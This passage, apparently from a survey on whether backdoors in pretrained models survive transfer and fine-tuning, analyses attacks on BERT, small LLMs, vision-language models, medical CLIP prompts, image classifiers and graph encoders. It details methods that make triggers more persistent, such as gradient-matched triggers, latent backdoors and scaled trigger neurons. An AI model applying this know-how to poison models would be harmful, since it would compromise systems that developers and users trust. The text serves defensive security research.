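For sentiment and toxicity, the full method worked almost as well when the attacker lacked the victim's dataset. However, many of the success rates are at or near 100%, which can hide differences between datasets. The differences are clearer in a second experiment, where the victim fine-tuned with larger steps and smaller batches. These settings lowered an untampered model's accuracy on SST-2 by two points.

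| Attacker's data (victim uses SST-2) | Plain poisoning | Penalty only | New embeddings only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 39.5% | 50.5% | 38.6% | 63.1% |
| IMDb | 10.3% | 29.6% | 30.1% | 52.8% |
| Yelp | 25.5% | 14.3% | 32.0% | 50.0% |
| Amazon | 14.7% | 10.3% | 32.7% | 55.8% |

An untampered model scores 6.3% here, so plain poisoning with IMDb had almost no effect. The penalty alone helped when the attacker had the victim's data, but it did worse than plain poisoning with Yelp and Amazon, so a gradient estimated from another domain was unreliable. The effect of the new embeddings depended much less on the attacker's dataset, probably because people use similar words for praise everywhere. Kurita and colleagues selected ten words from each of the three substitute datasets, and five words, "great", "excellent", "amazing", "perfect" and "best", appear in all three lists.

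### Length, vocabulary and class meaning

Plain poisoning with IMDb is the most striking failure, and none of these three differences explains it well. IMDb and SST-2 are both about films, so their vocabulary should be closer than that of SST-2 and Yelp. "Positive" means much the same in all four datasets. IMDb reviews are much longer than SST-2 sentences, but Yelp and Amazon reviews are also longer, and the backdoors planted with those two datasets transferred perfectly under ordinary fine-tuning.

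Tests with another language model, XLNet, make it even less likely that the datasets alone explain the results. With XLNet, plain poisoning reached 94.9% with IMDb and only 50.5% with Yelp, so the weak pair changed although the texts did not. The low clean accuracy of BERT after poisoning with IMDb suggests that the poisoning damaged the model in general.

Vocabulary may matter more for toxicity. The words most typical of non-toxic posts in OffensEval include "best", "new" and "thank". All three are on the Twitter list, but only "thank" is on the Jigsaw list. In the harsher fine-tuning test, the full method reached 91.3% with Twitter and 81.7% with Jigsaw. This gap is consistent with an effect of vocabulary, but plain poisoning did slightly better with Jigsaw in the same test. Annotators may also have defined toxicity differently in each dataset, and the experiment does not separate that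 from vocabulary.

Spam classifiers were hard to backdoor even when the attacker had the victim's data. Plain poisoning had a clean score of 41, which one would expect from a model that labels nearly every email legitimate, with or without a trigger. That would also explain its apparent success in the table. The full method kept the clean score high with Enron data, but its attack succeeded only 57.8% of the time. Kurita and colleagues suspect that the triggers have to outweigh very strong signals in spam, such as repeated mentions of drugs and get-rich-quick schemes.

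Switching to Lingspam did not reduce the backdoor's success rate, but it cut the clean score by 30 points. Words typical of legitimate mail include "language" and "linguistics" in Lingspam, and employees' names and "attached" in Enron. Legitimate mail therefore looks quite different in the two datasets, which may have contributed to the drop.

### Gradient conflict in newer models

Later experiments support the idea that gradients matter, but they also show that the first step can predict little. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in small generative language models using SST-2, then fine-tuned the models on clean SST-2 data. They measured the cosine similarity of the two gradients (their inner product after scaling each to length one). In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a rare-word trigger had a similarity of 0.20, and its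 success rate fell from 100% to 70%. A trigger chosen to make the gradients more similar had a similarity of 0.60, and its success rate stayed at 100%.

Cui and colleagues computed these gradients for embeddings in the model's last layer, not for its weights. The positive sign of the 0.20 similarity therefore does not directly show whether a change in the weights helps the backdoor, so it does not imply, under the formula above, that fine-tuning would strengthen both backdoors.

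Fine-tuning LLaMA3.2-1B on clean data from SST-2, the same dataset used for poisoning, cut the success rate of a rare-word trigger from 87% to 4%. The gradient-matched trigger lasted better, even when Cui and colleagues then trained a model on programming and mathematics. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, its success rate was 67% after that training. Mixing in some clean SST-2 examples preserved both the original skill and the backdoor better, raising sentiment accuracy from 81% to 88% and the trigger's success rate to 100%.

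*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu et al., 2026) applies the same first-step argument to models that fix software. The attacker knew the kind of task but did not have the developer's data. The paper separates the backdoor's initial strength from the agreement between its gradient and the gradient of clean training. When agreement was held close to zero, the weakest backdoors succeeded 23% of the time after fine-tuning and the strongest up to 95%. Among backdoors of similar strength, those with more agreement generally survived better, though not at every step.

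They also modified backdoors in three models so that the gradients agreed at release, as measured on the attacker's own clean data. After 3,000 fine-tuning steps on the developer's data, the success rates were 21%, 74% and 37%, compared with 8%, 20% and 7% without the change. Two of the three backdoors still failed most of the time. Agreement at release doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will survive, because both gradients change during fine-tuning.

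### Triggers that produce a fixed output vector

The attacks of Kurita and colleagues require a target class, so the attacker must know roughly what task the model will be used for. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) removed this requirement with an attack called NeuBA. During pretraining, the model learns to produce the same attacker-chosen output vector for any text that contains a certain trigger. The downstream developer's output layer then has to assign that vector to some class.

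Zhang and colleagues used their attack, NeuBA, to poison BERT with only a general collection of books, then fine-tuned it on SST-2, on OLID (the dataset behind OffensEval) and on Enron. They used six triggers with widely separated vectors so that each class would probably have at least one trigger leading to it. The best trigger for each class had an average success rate of between 92% and 100% over five fine-tuning runs, and clean performance hardly changed. Even on Enron, a single trigger made the model accept 92.5% of spam. One possible reason is that NeuBA replaces the whole output vector, so the spam signals in the rest of the email have less influence than in the earlier attack.

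The attacker loses control over which class a trigger produces. The output layer starts from random weights, so the same trigger can produce "positive" after one fine-tuning run and "negative" after another. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes how the attacker has to try the triggers on the finished model to find one that gives the desired answer. This requires access to the model, and a task with more classes than triggers will have some classes that no single trigger can produce.

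All the triggers can also lead to the same class, as happened in some image classifiers with batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using statistics from the data. When such a classifier sorted waste into "organic" and "recyclable", every trigger led to "organic". Zhang and colleagues suspect that the normalisation parameters stored the backdoor and that the change of data between pretraining and fine-tuning biased it.

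For text, however, one kind of distribution shift helps NeuBA. Triggers unlike any word in the fine-tuning data did much better than triggers that occurred in it, whose average success rate on Enron was below 20%. Fine-tuning changes how the model responds to the words in the victim's data, so a trigger lasts longer if nothing similar appears there.

### Disrupting a task without choosing the answer

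*BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack in which the attacker doesn't control the model's answer. BERT is pretrained by guessing hidden words. When a sentence contains a trigger, the attack sets a random word as the correct guess, so the model learns to represent such sentences badly. The attacker doesn't need a target class or an output vector.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned model on ten tasks, including question answering and finding names in text. With a trigger, accuracy on SST-2 fell to 51%, compared with 92% for an untampered model. On a task with three possible answers, it fell from 84% to 33%. Both scores are close to chance, so the trigger removed useful information but did not make every answer wrong. The trigger hurt question answering less, lowering its main score from 75 to 61.

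Changing the learning objective can stop a backdoor. When Chen and colleagues poisoned pretraining by making the target the opposite of the hidden word instead of a random word, triggers had almost no effect on the eight tasks they tested, and accuracy on SST-2 stayed at 92%. They suggest that opposites such as "good" and "bad" fit the same contexts, so a model can learn to swap them without changing its representation of the sentence much. A pretraining error that looks serious may therefore have little effect on downstream tasks.

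### Retests of NeuBA and BadPre

*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) retested NeuBA on BERT with nine datasets and got much less consistent results than Zhang and colleagues did. It also tested POR, a similar attack that chooses its output vectors differently. The table gives the success rates of both attacks after ordinary fine-tuning, using the first of two POR versions.

| Dataset | Untampered model | NeuBA | POR |
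|---|---|---|---|
| OLID (toxicity) | 31% | 88% | 100% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 8% | 76% | 100% |
| SST-5 (sentiment, five classes) | 25% | 74% | 100% |
| Lingspam (spam) | 4% | 41% | 98% |
| AG News (topic) | 6% | 35% | 78% |
| Enron (spam) | 0.4% | 31% | 59% |
| Twitter (toxicity) | 7% | 27% | 98% |
| Yelp (sentiment, five classes) | 12% | 24% | 80% |
| IMDb (sentiment) | 9% | 11% | 100% |

The choice of output vectors can matter more than the length of the text, even if long texts dilute a trigger. NeuBA did well on the short sentences of SST-2 and barely worked on the long reviews of IMDb, but it also did badly on short Twitter posts, and POR succeeded on nearly every IMDb review. The model matters too, since NeuBA reached 95% on the Twitter data when Zhao and colleagues used GPT-Neo, a generative model with 1.3 billion weights.

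*Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) reports a 99% success rate for BadPre on SST-2 after ordinary fine-tuning of BERT. This is compatible with the 51% accuracy that Chen and colleagues measured if the model gives almost every triggered sentence the same label. About half of the sentences belong to that class and are still counted as correct, while nearly all the others are misclassified.

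## Vision-language models tested on images and wording unlike the poisoned examples

The datasets in the BERT experiments differed in length, vocabulary and source at once, which made it hard to tell which difference weakened a backdoor. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) changed one thing at a time in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*. They studied vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in text. The models were always asked to describe the picture, and in the main experiments the attacker wanted the description to mention a banana.

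In these experiments, the attacker poisons the data for instruction tuning rather than pretraining. Instruction tuning is a later round of training that uses example questions and answers to teach a pretrained model to do what users ask. Nobody trains the model again afterwards, so the experiments don't show whether a backdoor survives later fine-tuning. But since no later training can overwrite the backdoor, and the model can always write "banana", any failure must come from how the model responds to the trigger when the images or wording are new.

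### Restyled pictures and reworded text

The attacker's training set began as ordinary photographs with questions and answers. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, redrew the photographs in one of two styles: "Expressionism", with vivid colours and simplified shapes, or "Realism", with cold, muted colours and fine detail. The language model GPT-3.5 Turbo shortened or lengthened either the questions or the answers while keeping their meaning. Only the attacker's data were changed in these ways; the test pictures were always ordinary photographs from two standard collections, COCO and Flickr30K.

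The main model was OpenFlamingo, and the ten existing attacks fell into three types:

- Static triggers are the same on every input. BadNets adds a small patch of noise to the picture, and Blended lays a faint noise image over all of it. TextBadNets adds rare letter strings to the question, and AddSent adds a fixed sentence.
- Content-aware triggers alter the input's own features. LowFrequency changes the smooth, large-scale parts of a picture, WaNet warps it slightly, and StyleBkd rewrites the question in the style of Shakespeare.
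- Model-adaptive triggers come from optimisation against a model. InputAware generates a pattern for each picture, GCG searches for a string of unusual characters, and DualKey combines an optimised patch with special words in the question.

Liang and colleagues measure how well a backdoor generalises with a score called ASR-G. It is the attack's success rate after training on the changed data divided by its success rate after training on the original data, capped at 1. Read literally, their definition of the two rates would give a failed attack a perfect score, but the reported figures follow this ratio. The score does not show how well an attack worked to begin with, so the table below gives the success rates themselves, for COCO photographs with 5% of the training examples poisoned. The rates for the original style come from the first version of the paper, *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against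 Large Vision-Language Models* (2024).

| Trigger | Type | Original style | Expressionism | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | static | 99.5% | 7.7% | 14.3% |
| Blended | static | 99.8% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| LowFrequency | content-aware | 90.5% | 51.5% | 1.0% |
| WaNet | content-aware | 70.2% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| InputAware | model-adaptive | 53.2% | 32.7% | 7.5% |
| DualKey | model-adaptive | 76.7% | 97.4% | 39.9% |

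Restyling harmed the model's ordinary captions much less than it harmed most of the backdoors. For the BadNets model, a score of similarity to human captions fell from 89 to 83 with either style. When the test photographs came from Flickr30K instead of COCO, with no restyling, the caption score dropped to 46, but BadNets succeeded every time. How much a shift harms normal performance is therefore a poor guide to how much it weakens a backdoor.

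Liang and colleagues attribute the worse results with Realism to a larger difference from the original data, but their own measurement hardly supports this. They used another model, CLIP, to score how well each picture matched its text, then compared the distributions of scores before and after the change. The difference was about 0.60 for both styles, on a scale from 0 to 1. BadNets also did slightly better with Realism than with Expressionism.

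The results do not seem to be specific to the image generator. The paper's supplementary material (2025) gives success rates on images corrupted by noise, motion blur, changed brightness or snow. Blended's success rate stayed at 95% or higher, while LowFrequency's ranged from 3% to 50%.

### How a patch comes to depend on the picture around it

BadNets is the most puzzling failure in the table, because its patch can be added to a painting as easily as to a photograph. Heat maps in the supplementary material indicate that the patch still worked on pictures in the style used for training. On ordinary photographs, the model paid less attention to the patch and more to the rest of the picture.

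Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had not separated the patch from the style. Every patched picture in training was also restyled. A model could therefore fit the data equally well by responding to the patch in any picture or only in pictures of that style, and nothing in training favoured the more general rule.

They tested this by putting some of the original photographs back into the training set.

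| Share of training pictures restyled | BadNets, Expressionism | BadNets, Realism |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92.6% | 86.0% |
| 98% | 87.6% | 44.5% |
| 100% | 7.7% | 14.3% |

When the training images were restyled as Expressionist pictures, mixing in 2% ordinary photographs restored most of the backdoor's effect. If the poisoned examples were spread evenly, patched photographs made up only 0.1% of the training set. In a separate experiment that used only ordinary photographs, poisoning 0.1% of them gave a success rate of 0.7%, so the few patched photographs probably did not create the backdoor by themselves. More likely, the model learned to respond to the patch from the restyled pictures and learned from the photographs that the style was irrelevant.

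WaNet needed far more original photographs. It succeeded only 11% of the time when 80% of the pictures were in the Expressionist style, and 45% of the time when 60% were. WaNet's trigger is a warp, which may be harder for a model to learn separately from the content because it exists only as a distortion of the picture.

Mixed data also helped the attacker in a larger test with about 350,000 examples from several sources, including restyled examples. BadNets succeeded on 81% of COCO photographs even though the attacker had poisoned only 0.2% of the examples. Poisoning a small share of a varied collection may therefore work better than poisoning a much larger share of a collection with only one narrow kind of picture.

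Some backdoors depend less on their surroundings. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) tested an object detector with objects and triggers placed on ten backgrounds. Its confidence stayed steady for the trigger but fluctuated for ordinary objects, which it recognised partly from the scenes where they usually appear.

Changing the trigger itself is a separate problem. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) showed that static triggers are fragile when their appearance or position differs between training and use. *Lilith* (2026) said the conditions for generalising across a broad change of trigger were still insufficiently understood.

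### Do triggers that ignore the content transfer better?

Liang and colleagues draw a general rule from their experiments: a trigger carries over better if it is distinctive and does not rely on a particular model's gradients or on features of a particular distribution. The picture results support this only in part. Averaging the ratios of new to original success on COCO, with each ratio capped at 1, gives these figures:

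| Type of trigger | Expressionism | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Content-aware | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Model-adaptive | 0.81 | 0.33 |

Content-aware triggers did worst in both styles, as the rule predicts. But static triggers ranked first only with Realism, and only because Blended raised their average. Each average covers just two attacks, so it is weak evidence about the trigger types, and the gap between BadNets and Blended is larger than any gap between the types.

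DualKey's high score with Expressionism is also weak evidence for model-adaptive triggers. Its success rate was 97% when all the training pictures were restyled but only 1% when a fifth were. A smaller shift should not reduce the success rate so much more, so the attack's training was probably unstable.

Blended may succeed more because its trigger is strong than because the trigger is independent of the image's content. Blended changes every part of the picture and fades the original to 80% of its strength. On a standard measure of image quality, where a lower number means more alteration, it scores 14.5 and BadNets scores 20.3. This explanation fits the number-line example, in which a larger trigger still worked under a larger shift. It also fits Liang and colleagues' conclusion that a trigger competes with the rest of the picture for influence over the answer.

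How much a trigger alters the picture does not fully explain its success rate. The first version of the paper also tested a yellow oval, chosen to suit the target word "banana". It altered pictures less than BadNets did, with a quality score of 23.7, but its success rate was 94% with Expressionism and 77% with Realism.

The rule fits the results for questions better. AddSent, TextBadNets and GCG all succeeded about 97% of the time or more on Flickr30K, whether the attacker's training questions were longer or shorter than the originals. GCG uses a model's gradients to find its string, but the string is then the same for every question. Success seems to depend on whether the trigger varies with the content when someone uses it, not on how the attacker found it.

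StyleBkd, which rewrites the whole question, managed only 13% with lengthened questions and 24% with shortened ones. Much of that weakness was there from the start. The ASR-G for the shortened questions is 0.93, which implies an original success rate of about 25%. Lengthening the questions therefore roughly halved the rate, and shortening them hardly changed it. (The printed score for the lengthened questions, 0.01, does not fit these figures and looks like a misprint.)

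Changing the training answers did little harm to most of the picture attacks, probably because it leaves the triggered inputs unchanged. WaNet rose from 70% to more than 90% with both kinds of answer. In the 2024 version of the paper, however, DualKey reached 95% with one kind of answer and 2% with the other, so the 2025 paper's conclusion that such changes help all attacks is too strong.

### Backdoored prompts moved between medical models

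In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) kept the backdoor fixed and changed the pretrained model. The backdoor is in a learned prompt, which hospitals could download from a public repository and use with their own models.

The attack comes from *BAPLe* (Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024). The models classify a medical image by choosing the class whose text description has the embedding closest to the image's. The attacker learns a prompt that goes before the class names, and also learns faint noise that is added to the image with a small patch. Both encoders stay frozen, so this test avoids the complications of retraining an image encoder. On three chest X-ray datasets, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time against the model it was made for.

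Khan and colleagues then applied the same prompt and trigger, unchanged, to a different model. They measured the loss by subtracting the transferred attack's success rate from that of an attack made for the receiving model. The loss was less than 10 percentage points from MedCLIP to BiomedCLIP. Attacks made for BiomedCLIP almost always succeed, so the transferred ones must still have worked roughly 90% of the time. The backdoors weakened considerably in the opposite direction.

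Two models for tissue images, PLIP and QuiltNet, gave similar results. Transfer was weakest on Kather, a set of bowel-tissue images, and strongest on DigestPath, which tests tumour detection. On DigestPath the backdoor remained almost as effective, although accuracy on clean images fell substantially. The models may have assigned some of the misclassified images to the target class even without the trigger, and measuring the flip rate would show whether this happened.

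### Pretraining data or model design?

The asymmetry between MedCLIP and BiomedCLIP might come from their pretraining data. *MedCLIP* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes pretraining on about 600,000 chest X-rays and a collection of radiology reports. *BiomedCLIP* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes pretraining on 15 million figures and captions from scientific papers, covering X-rays, microscopy, charts and many other kinds of image. Because its pretraining was broader, BiomedCLIP may respond to patterns that work on MedCLIP, while a trigger made for BiomedCLIP may rely on features that MedCLIP never learned.

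But the models also have different image and text encoders, so the same prompt numbers need not have the same effect in both. BiomedCLIP was trained to match each figure with its own caption and separate it from the other captions, while MedCLIP's training objective also rewarded matching an X-ray with another patient's report of similar findings.

BiomedCLIP may be easier to backdoor than MedCLIP. Hanif and colleagues also trained prompts with an ordinary BadNets patch, separately for each model. The success rates on the three X-ray datasets were 94% to 100% for BiomedCLIP and 28% to 51% for MedCLIP. Transfer can't explain this gap, because each attack was made for the model it was tested on. The same difference in susceptibility could help a transferred attack succeed in BiomedCLIP and fail in MedCLIP, even if the difference in pretraining data had no direct effect on transfer.

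The symmetric results for the two tissue models, QuiltNet and PLIP, could reflect similar data, similar models or both, so they don't settle the question either. *Quilt-1M* (2023) describes QuiltNet as a version of OpenAI's CLIP trained further on tissue images. PLIP has the same general design and was also trained on tissue images. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to pretrain one design with one objective on two different datasets, then transfer backdoored prompts in both directions between the resulting models.

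## Image classifiers reused for a new set of classes: traffic signs and the latent backdoor

A vision-language model can always write "banana", but an image classifier has to choose from a fixed list of classes. Developers who reuse a classifier for a new task usually replace the list, and the new one may not include the class the attacker wanted. Gu and colleagues tested such a case in 2017, in the same paper as the stop sign sticker, by turning a backdoored classifier of American traffic signs into a classifier of Swedish ones.

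### From American to Swedish signs

The American network sorts signs into three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The Swedish dataset has five: information, mandatory, prohibitory, warning and other. The network's convolutional layers extract visual features, and its fully connected layers turn those features into a class. The victim keeps the convolutional layers unchanged and trains three new fully connected layers on clean Swedish signs.

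The resulting network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A sticker can also confuse a network that has no backdoor, so Gu and colleagues repeated the procedure with an untampered American network. This time the trigger lowered accuracy from 72.7% to 70.2%, which suggests that the backdoor caused about 11 of the 13 points lost. The backdoor's share of the loss was much smaller for warning signs, where the trigger lowered accuracy by 23 points in the backdoored network and 17 in the untampered one.

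The backdoor was far more effective before transfer. The American network in this experiment was probably one that Gu and colleagues had trained to give triggered signs a random wrong class, and it classified only 1.3% of triggered American signs correctly.

In the last convolutional layer of the American network, three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present. The same neurons responded to triggered Swedish signs, so trigger detection had survived the change of images. An attacker can strengthen this response by scaling up the neurons' input weights before releasing the network.

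| American network | Clean Swedish signs | Triggered Swedish signs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untampered | 72.7% | 70.2% | 2.5 points |
| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 points |
| Backdoored, weights × 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 21.6 points |
| Backdoored, weights × 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 points |
| Backdoored, weights × 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | 28.1 points |
| Backdoored, weights × 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | 28.6 points |

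Beyond a multiplier of about 50, clean and triggered accuracy fall together, so the attacker gains almost nothing. Gu and colleagues summarise the experiment as a 25% drop in accuracy, which seems to refer to a multiplier of 20. At that setting, accuracy is 25 points below the untampered network's on triggered signs and 4 points below on clean signs.

### Why the trigger causes errors but not a chosen answer

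In the American network, the fully connected layers turned the activity of the trigger neurons into a wrong answer. The victim replaced those layers and trained the new ones only on clean signs, which hardly activate the trigger neurons. A weight that receives almost no input gets almost no gradient, so the weights leading out of those neurons probably stayed close to their random starting values. When a sign carries the trigger, the neurons add an arbitrary amount to the score of each class. This sometimes changes the answer, and does so more often if the attacker has strengthened the neurons.

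The change of classes makes it even harder for an attacker to choose the network's answer. Suppose the attacker had trained the American network to answer "speed limit" when it saw the trigger. The Swedish list has no such class. Speed limits would presumably count as prohibitory signs, but nothing in the clean Swedish data connects the trigger with prohibitory signs. "Warning" is on both lists, but the new layers learn from scratch which features indicate a warning sign. The trigger would reliably produce the answer "warning" only if it made the convolutional layers output those features.

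Gu and colleagues' attack was untargeted, so it did not need to make the Swedish network output a particular class. They report how often the network was wrong, but not which wrong classes it output. It may have output one class more often than the others, since the random weights are fixed once training ends, but the attacker could not have known in advance which one.

### Matching a class that the model does not have yet

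In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) designed an attack called the latent backdoor, which ties the trigger to the features of a class instead of to a label. The attacker picks a class that the pretrained model does not recognise but that a downstream developer is likely to add, such as a particular politician in a face-recognition system.

Let g(x) be the output of the model's first K layers for an image x, and let c be the average of g over the attacker's images of the target class. The attacker trains the model to minimise

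classification loss + λ × distance between g(triggered image) and c

The distance is the mean squared difference, and λ sets how much the match counts relative to ordinary accuracy. After this training, any image with the trigger resembles the target class from layer K onwards. On traffic signs, random trigger patterns had success rates below 20%, while a pattern chosen to bring images close to c reached 100%.

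The released model has no output for the target class, so the backdoor is incomplete until a developer adds one. The developer's classifier is h(g(x)), where g is the first K layers and h is the rest. If the developer freezes at least the first K layers, g doesn't change. If g also gives a triggered image and a real image of the target class identical outputs, h must classify both the same way, whatever data and classes the developer used to train it. So once h learns to recognise that real image as the target class, it also assigns the triggered image to that class.

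In practice the match is only approximate, so it also matters how sensitive h is to small differences. Suppose the target class leads every other class by a score of m at the point c, and each unit of distance from c changes that lead by at most S. Then h still assigns the target class to a triggered image at distance d from c if S × d is less than m. For example, with m = 1, S = 2 and d = 0.3, the lead shrinks by at most 0.6, so the backdoor works. Yao and colleagues conclude that triggered images reach the target class as reliably as real images of that class, but this holds only if the match is close enough for the particular h.

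### What the attacker must know

The attacker needs no access to the developer's data or training, but must correctly guess a class that the developer will include and obtain images of it. The attacker also needs images of other classes from a similar task. For example, if the pretrained model recognises faces and the developer wants to identify people by their irises, the attacker must first collect iris images of other people and retrain the model on them.

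The attacker must also know which layers the developer will freeze. This is fairly easy to predict, because whoever publishes a pretrained model usually recommends which layers to keep. Yao and colleagues point out that tutorials from Google and Facebook advised developers to train only the last layer. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) describes much the same practice, in which fine-tuning an image encoder generally means freezing it or making minor adjustments to it.

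### Digits, signs, faces and irises

Yao and colleagues tested the attack on four tasks. In each, the target class was new to the pretrained model, and the attacker had between 3 and 50 images of it from the same dataset the developer used. The last column gives the results for an attacker with only one image.

| Pretrained on → reused for | Layers frozen | Success | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy, untampered | Success with one image |
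|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4 → digits 5–9 | 3 of 4 | 96.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 46.6% |
| German signs → US signs | 6 of 8 | 100% | 85.6% | 84.7% | 70.1% |
| Celebrities' faces → other people's faces | 14 of 16 | 100% | 91.8% | 97.4% | 92.4% |
| Celebrities' faces → irises | 15 of 16 | 100% | 90.8% | 90.4% | 78.6% |

The latent backdoor and the Swedish experiment both carried a backdoor from a classifier of one country's traffic signs to a classifier of another's, with the convolutional layers frozen, but only the latent backdoor produced the attacker's chosen class every time. The comparison is rough because the networks and datasets were different.

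Yao and colleagues measured the attack's success mainly on the attacker's own kind of images, such as German signs with the trigger, which the American classifier put in the target class. This could make the attack look more transferable than it is, since the attacker had trained the match on German signs. However, they report the same success when they added the trigger to the developer's test images, so the match also held for American signs.

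The success rate also includes some images that would land in the target class without a trigger. A classifier of the digits 5 to 9 must assign a 3 to one of five wrong classes, so about a fifth of such images might land in the target class by chance. This matters little for a success rate of 97%, but it makes the 47% from a single image less impressive.

In a more demanding test, the attacker's images of the target came from a different source than the developer's:

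- For traffic signs, the attacker photographed stop signs on an American street with a phone. The attack succeeded 100% of the time, or 67% with a single photograph.
- For irises, the attacker cropped the eyes from five portraits found online, while the developer used phone photographs of eight volunteers. Success was 91%, or 77% with one image.
- For politicians' faces, the attacker used ten low-resolution portraits and the developer used frames from high-resolution videos. Success was 99.8%, or 90% with one image.

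A modest difference in image source therefore did little to weaken the attack as long as the attacker had the right class. But in every case the attacker had prepared for the right kind of task, even when the original model had been built for a different one. *The Ripple Effect* (2025) similarly argues that research on backdoors in transfer learning assumes a downstream task that is the same as the poisoned one or resembles it. Its example is a model transferred from American to Swedish traffic signs.

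### Fine-tuning the layers that hold the match

Yao and colleagues then varied how many layers the developer froze in the face task, with the match at layer 14 of 16. The success rate dropped to 0% as soon as fine-tuning changed the layers that produce the match. The fall from 99% to 0% that Jin and colleagues cite for full fine-tuning can therefore happen without retraining every layer.

One likely reason for such a complete failure is that the developer's data include real images of the target class but no triggered ones. As the features of that class change during training, the later layers keep learning to recognise it, but nothing in the data keeps the features of triggered images close to those of the class.

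An attacker could try to place the match in an earlier layer so that fewer layers have to stay frozen. When Yao and colleagues did this, the success rate fell sharply. They suggest that they lacked the data and computing power to match the output of the early layers, which is large and can contain about 25,000 numbers in the face model.

Fine-tuning more layers also lowered clean accuracy, which Yao and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the developer's small dataset of about 6,000 images of 65 people. Developers with little data therefore have a reason to keep layers frozen, which lets a latent backdoor survive.

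### Whether new classes or new weights are the barrier

The face experiment gives the clearest evidence, because changing only the set of retrained layers, with the same classes, images and target, cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0%. In the traffic-sign experiment, the developer replaced all 43 German classes with 17 American ones, and the attack still succeeded every time. So if the target class exists downstream, the barrier to the latent backdoor is the change of weights.

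*CorruptEncoder* (2022) also found that the other classes have little effect on the attack's success. Its attack poisons an image encoder's pretraining data so that downstream classifiers assign images containing the trigger to one chosen class, such as "dog". On three downstream tasks, each with a random selection of classes that included the target, the attack succeeded 89.9%, 91.6% and 90.1% of the time.

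An ordinary backdoor can fail to transfer even when the downstream task includes its target class. In *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* (2023), the attacker poisoned classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, usually with "banana" as the target. The developer then fine-tuned them to locate objects in photographs from COCO, which also has a "banana" class. Ordinary backdoors had a success rate of almost 0%, while an attack designed for this kind of transfer exceeded 80%. The task, the images and the weights all changed, so the experiment does not show which change made the ordinary backdoors fail.

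The Swedish experiment is also ambiguous because the developer changed the list of classes and discarded the fully connected layers in the same step. Discarding those layers would have broken the link to a chosen answer even if the classes had stayed the same. Retraining them on clean American signs would show how much of the loss came from the new classes, but Gu and colleagues did not report such a test.

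If the downstream task lacks the target class, the attacker cannot get the intended answer even when the layers are frozen. A triggered image would still have the features of the target, such as an American stop sign, but a classifier without that class would have to assign the image to another, perhaps the most similar one. The attacker can reduce this risk by targeting several classes, each with its own trigger. In the test with politicians, the attack's success rate stayed close to 100% with up to three targets but fell to 60% with nine.

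## Graph encoders reused across datasets, domains and tasks

Graph encoders can face a much larger change in inputs than a traffic-sign classifier reused in another country. The classifier still receives photographs of signs, while a graph encoder may move from shopping data to scientific papers. CrossBA, an attack by Lyu and colleagues, had a success rate of at least 87% in each of 132 tests across changes in semantic space, structure and objective, even though they expect such changes to hinder a backdoor.

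In all these tests, the downstream user freezes the encoder and trains only a prompt, plus a small output layer in some methods, so later training can't overwrite the backdoor.

### How a graph encoder reads its input

In the citation network Cora, nodes are papers and links are citations. In Amazon-Photo, nodes are products and links join products that people often buy together.

Graph encoders mix neighbours' embeddings in every layer, a process called message passing. Lyu and colleagues use two layers, so a node's embedding depends on everything up to two links away. The encoder can then combine the node embeddings into one embedding for the whole graph.

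The simplest rule is to average the values of a node and its neighbours. Suppose a node and its three neighbours each have the value 1. If an attacker links a trigger node with value 11 to that node, the average rises from 1 to 3. With 30 neighbours, it rises only to about 1.3. The same trigger can therefore have a weaker effect in a network where nodes have more neighbours.

*Graph Contrastive Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) looked for this effect in BlogCatalog, a network of bloggers. In one test, all 13 failed attacks were on nodes with at least 40 neighbours. However, only 12 of the 155 attacked nodes had fewer than 40, and there was about a one-in-three chance that all 12 of those attacks would succeed even if the number of neighbours made no difference.

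In contrastive pretraining, the encoder learns to match each graph with a copy in which the developer has randomly added or removed links. Another common objective is link prediction, in which the model learns to predict which nodes are connected. *LEDA* (2026), a paper on pretraining with graphs from several domains, argues that contrastive learning tends to push graphs from different domains apart, while link prediction concentrates on local structure. The choice of objective could therefore affect how the encoder responds to a trigger in an unfamiliar kind of graph.

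The downstream user adapts the encoder with one of three prompt methods. ProG attaches a small learned graph to the input as a prompt. ProG-Meta uses meta-learning to train this prompt on many small tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. GraphPrompt reweights the node embeddings. In the experiments, the ProG methods use contrastive pretraining and GraphPrompt uses link prediction.

### Five contexts

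Lyu and colleagues define five contexts, listed here roughly from the smallest difference to the largest.

| Context | Pretraining data → downstream data | Semantic space | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-distribution | Cora → Cora | Same features and classes | Clusters cut from the network → surroundings of single nodes |
| Cross-class | Some of Cora's classes → its other classes | Same features, new classes | Two separate parts of one network |
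| Cross-dataset | Cora → CiteSeer; Amazon-Computers → Amazon-Photo | Related subject matter, new classes | Two networks of the same kind |
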